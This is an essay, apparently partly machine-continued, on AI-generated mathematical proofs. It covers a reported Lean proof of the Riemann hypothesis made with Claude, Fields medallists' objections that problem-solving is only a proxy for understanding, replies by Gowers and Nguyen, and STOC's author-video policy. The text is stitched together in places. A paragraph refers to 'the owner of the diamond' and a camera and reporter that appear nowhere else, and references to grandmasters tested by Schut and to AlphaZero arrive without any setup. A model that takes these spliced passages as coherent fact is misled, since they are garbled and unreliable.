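In mathematics, every step of an argument can be exact and checkable even though no one understands the whole. One example is the 2016 computer proof that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be divided into two groups without at least one group containing a Pythagorean triple (three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c²). Software has checked the proof, but at about 200 terabytes it is too long for a person to read.

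A formula estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. Up to a million, it gives about 78,628, which is about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error stays small however far one counts. At a million, it implies an error of at most about 550.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was released as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, without an ordinary paper. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. One of the independent checking programs accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification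 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The certificate covers four questions:

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it |
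| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement and not another? | Two independent programs compared them |
| Is the proof valid? | Several separately written checkers accepted it |

Only the first question requires someone to understand the mathematics, and they need to understand only the statement, which is far shorter than the proof. The owner of the diamond has no such statement. She would have to write "the diamond is in the vault" in a language so exact that a program could verify it without relying on the camera, the system or the reporter.

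A readable proof still needs this kind of check. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft within hours.

### Alien concepts or sheer length

A proof can be hard to understand because it uses ideas that people don't have, or because it is too long and badly organised. The evidence so far points mostly to length. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that a written version of the proof ran to about 60,000 pages, and quotes Alpöge as saying, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

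An early guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and three main steps. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function lie on a particular line. The first step uses several branches of modern number theory to show that certain sums over primes stay below a limit across very long ranges. The second shows that there are no zeros to the right of the line, because one would push such a sum over the limit. The third rules out zeros to the left, because the function's symmetry would give each one a partner on the right. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, and following the outline falls far short of understanding why that step works. But number theorists already use the tools the guide lists, such as Galois representations.

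Mathematicians have got further in understanding a related proof. On 6 October, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that still has most of its consequences. Experts then worked through the argument. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relied on, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had expected to need new concepts, but the proof uses hidden connections between old ones.

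These systems learned from human mathematics, so we would expect them to use its concepts. AlphaZero learned without human games, so it is better evidence of what a machine might invent by itself.

### Solving problems as a proxy

Before either proof appeared, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were approaching the subject. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems, but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

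The medallists argue that a solved problem used to be a good sign that understanding had grown. Someone who solved a famous problem had almost always found a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn it from a textbook. When a company uses famous problems as a benchmark, it can get the solution without the new idea or the years of discussion. The medallists fear that a flood of "true/false" statements will destroy problems that might have led people to new ideas. They also complain of rushed announcements that fail to credit earlier work, and point out that mathematicians often give students problems to develop their skills.

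Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of this, but wrote in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that he didn't think understanding was every mathematician's main aim. Some mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so. He saw no reason to tell them their temperament was wrong.

Gowers accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He didn't prove the theorem, but when he later learned about such sequences at school, he understood them much better because he had found them himself, a benefit that a finished proof would not have given him.

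Gowers led a group at Cambridge that tried to make computers prove theorems by working out how people do it. Language models now prove theorems without any such insight, and Gowers writes that his group has had to accept Sutton's bitter lesson. He still thinks it is worth finding out how people prove theorems in order to understand people, but the work no longer has the same practical purpose.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees with the medallists more sharply. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't digested. For instance, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, which no individual can fully absorb. He calls understanding partly a luxury, and compares the change to satellite navigation, which nobody regrets and which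 made it easy to find one's longitude.

Nguyen is right about how mathematicians work, but his example differs from the Riemann proof. Although no one person has absorbed the whole classification, people wrote its parts, and each author could explain their own. When Alpöge released his proof, nobody could explain large parts of it, though this may be temporary.

M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, accepts that mathematics is about understanding but blames mathematicians for the mismatch. He argues that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish, so mathematicians can hardly be surprised when companies build machines that excel at producing results. On this view, problem-solving was already a weak measure, and AI exposed its weakness.

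### Rewarding explanations

If solved problems no longer show that understanding has grown, mathematicians need another measure. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes giving academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes these as answers to the question "how would you think of that?" A motivated explanation has to establish the problem before introducing the definition that solves it, whereas a proof can begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere. The explanation may also start with a nearly correct idea and show where it fails. Sanderson concedes that no program will ever check such explanations the way Lean checks proofs.

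STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is already trying to test authors' understanding. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI makes it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding the problem or the field. Authors may use AI, but for the 2027 conference they had to submit a video with every paper. *Author Video Instructions* says the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and explain the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. At least one author must be visible, and AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

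The video is also only a proxy for understanding. An author could rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and reviewers can't question a recording. Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters a harder test by asking them to solve new positions. A reviewer could similarly change one assumption in a theorem and ask the author, live, which step of the proof would fail. That would take far more of the reviewers' time, and STOC was expecting 1,200 to 1,600 submissions or more, up from about 800. STOC describes its new rules as experiments.

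### When a verified result is enough

People often use things without understanding them. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although scientists still don't fully agree on how they work. Patients want to be unconscious during an operation and wake up afterwards, and long experience shows that anaesthetics do this. If an AI system discovered a better anaesthetic, good trials would be reason enough to use it.

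Drug trials cover only the kinds of people who took part, at the doses they took. Someone who understands how a drug works can also predict what will happen in cases that nobody has tested, such as a dangerous interaction with another medicine.

Engineers need to understand a bridge's design but not how the designer came up with it. They can't test a bridge in every storm, so they calculate how its parts will bear the load. If an AI system proposes a strange shape, they can do the same calculations. They would have a problem only if the design used a material or principle that their theory didn't cover.

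A proof has an advantage over both because it covers every case the theorem describes. Anyone who needs only the theorem can rely on a proof that nobody understands. In the 1970s, for example, Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if an extended form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. For a 100-digit number, a later version requires a simple calculation with each whole number up to about 106,000. Alpöge's proof also covers the extended form, so a number that passes is now definitely prime. A programmer can use the test without knowing why it works.

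The number theorist who wants to know why the theorem is true has gained much less so far. The proof will have served its purpose for her when she can use its ideas on a problem of her own. Homework likewise serves its purpose when the student can use the ideas in it. The teacher already knows the answer, so a correct one from a machine is no use to either of them.
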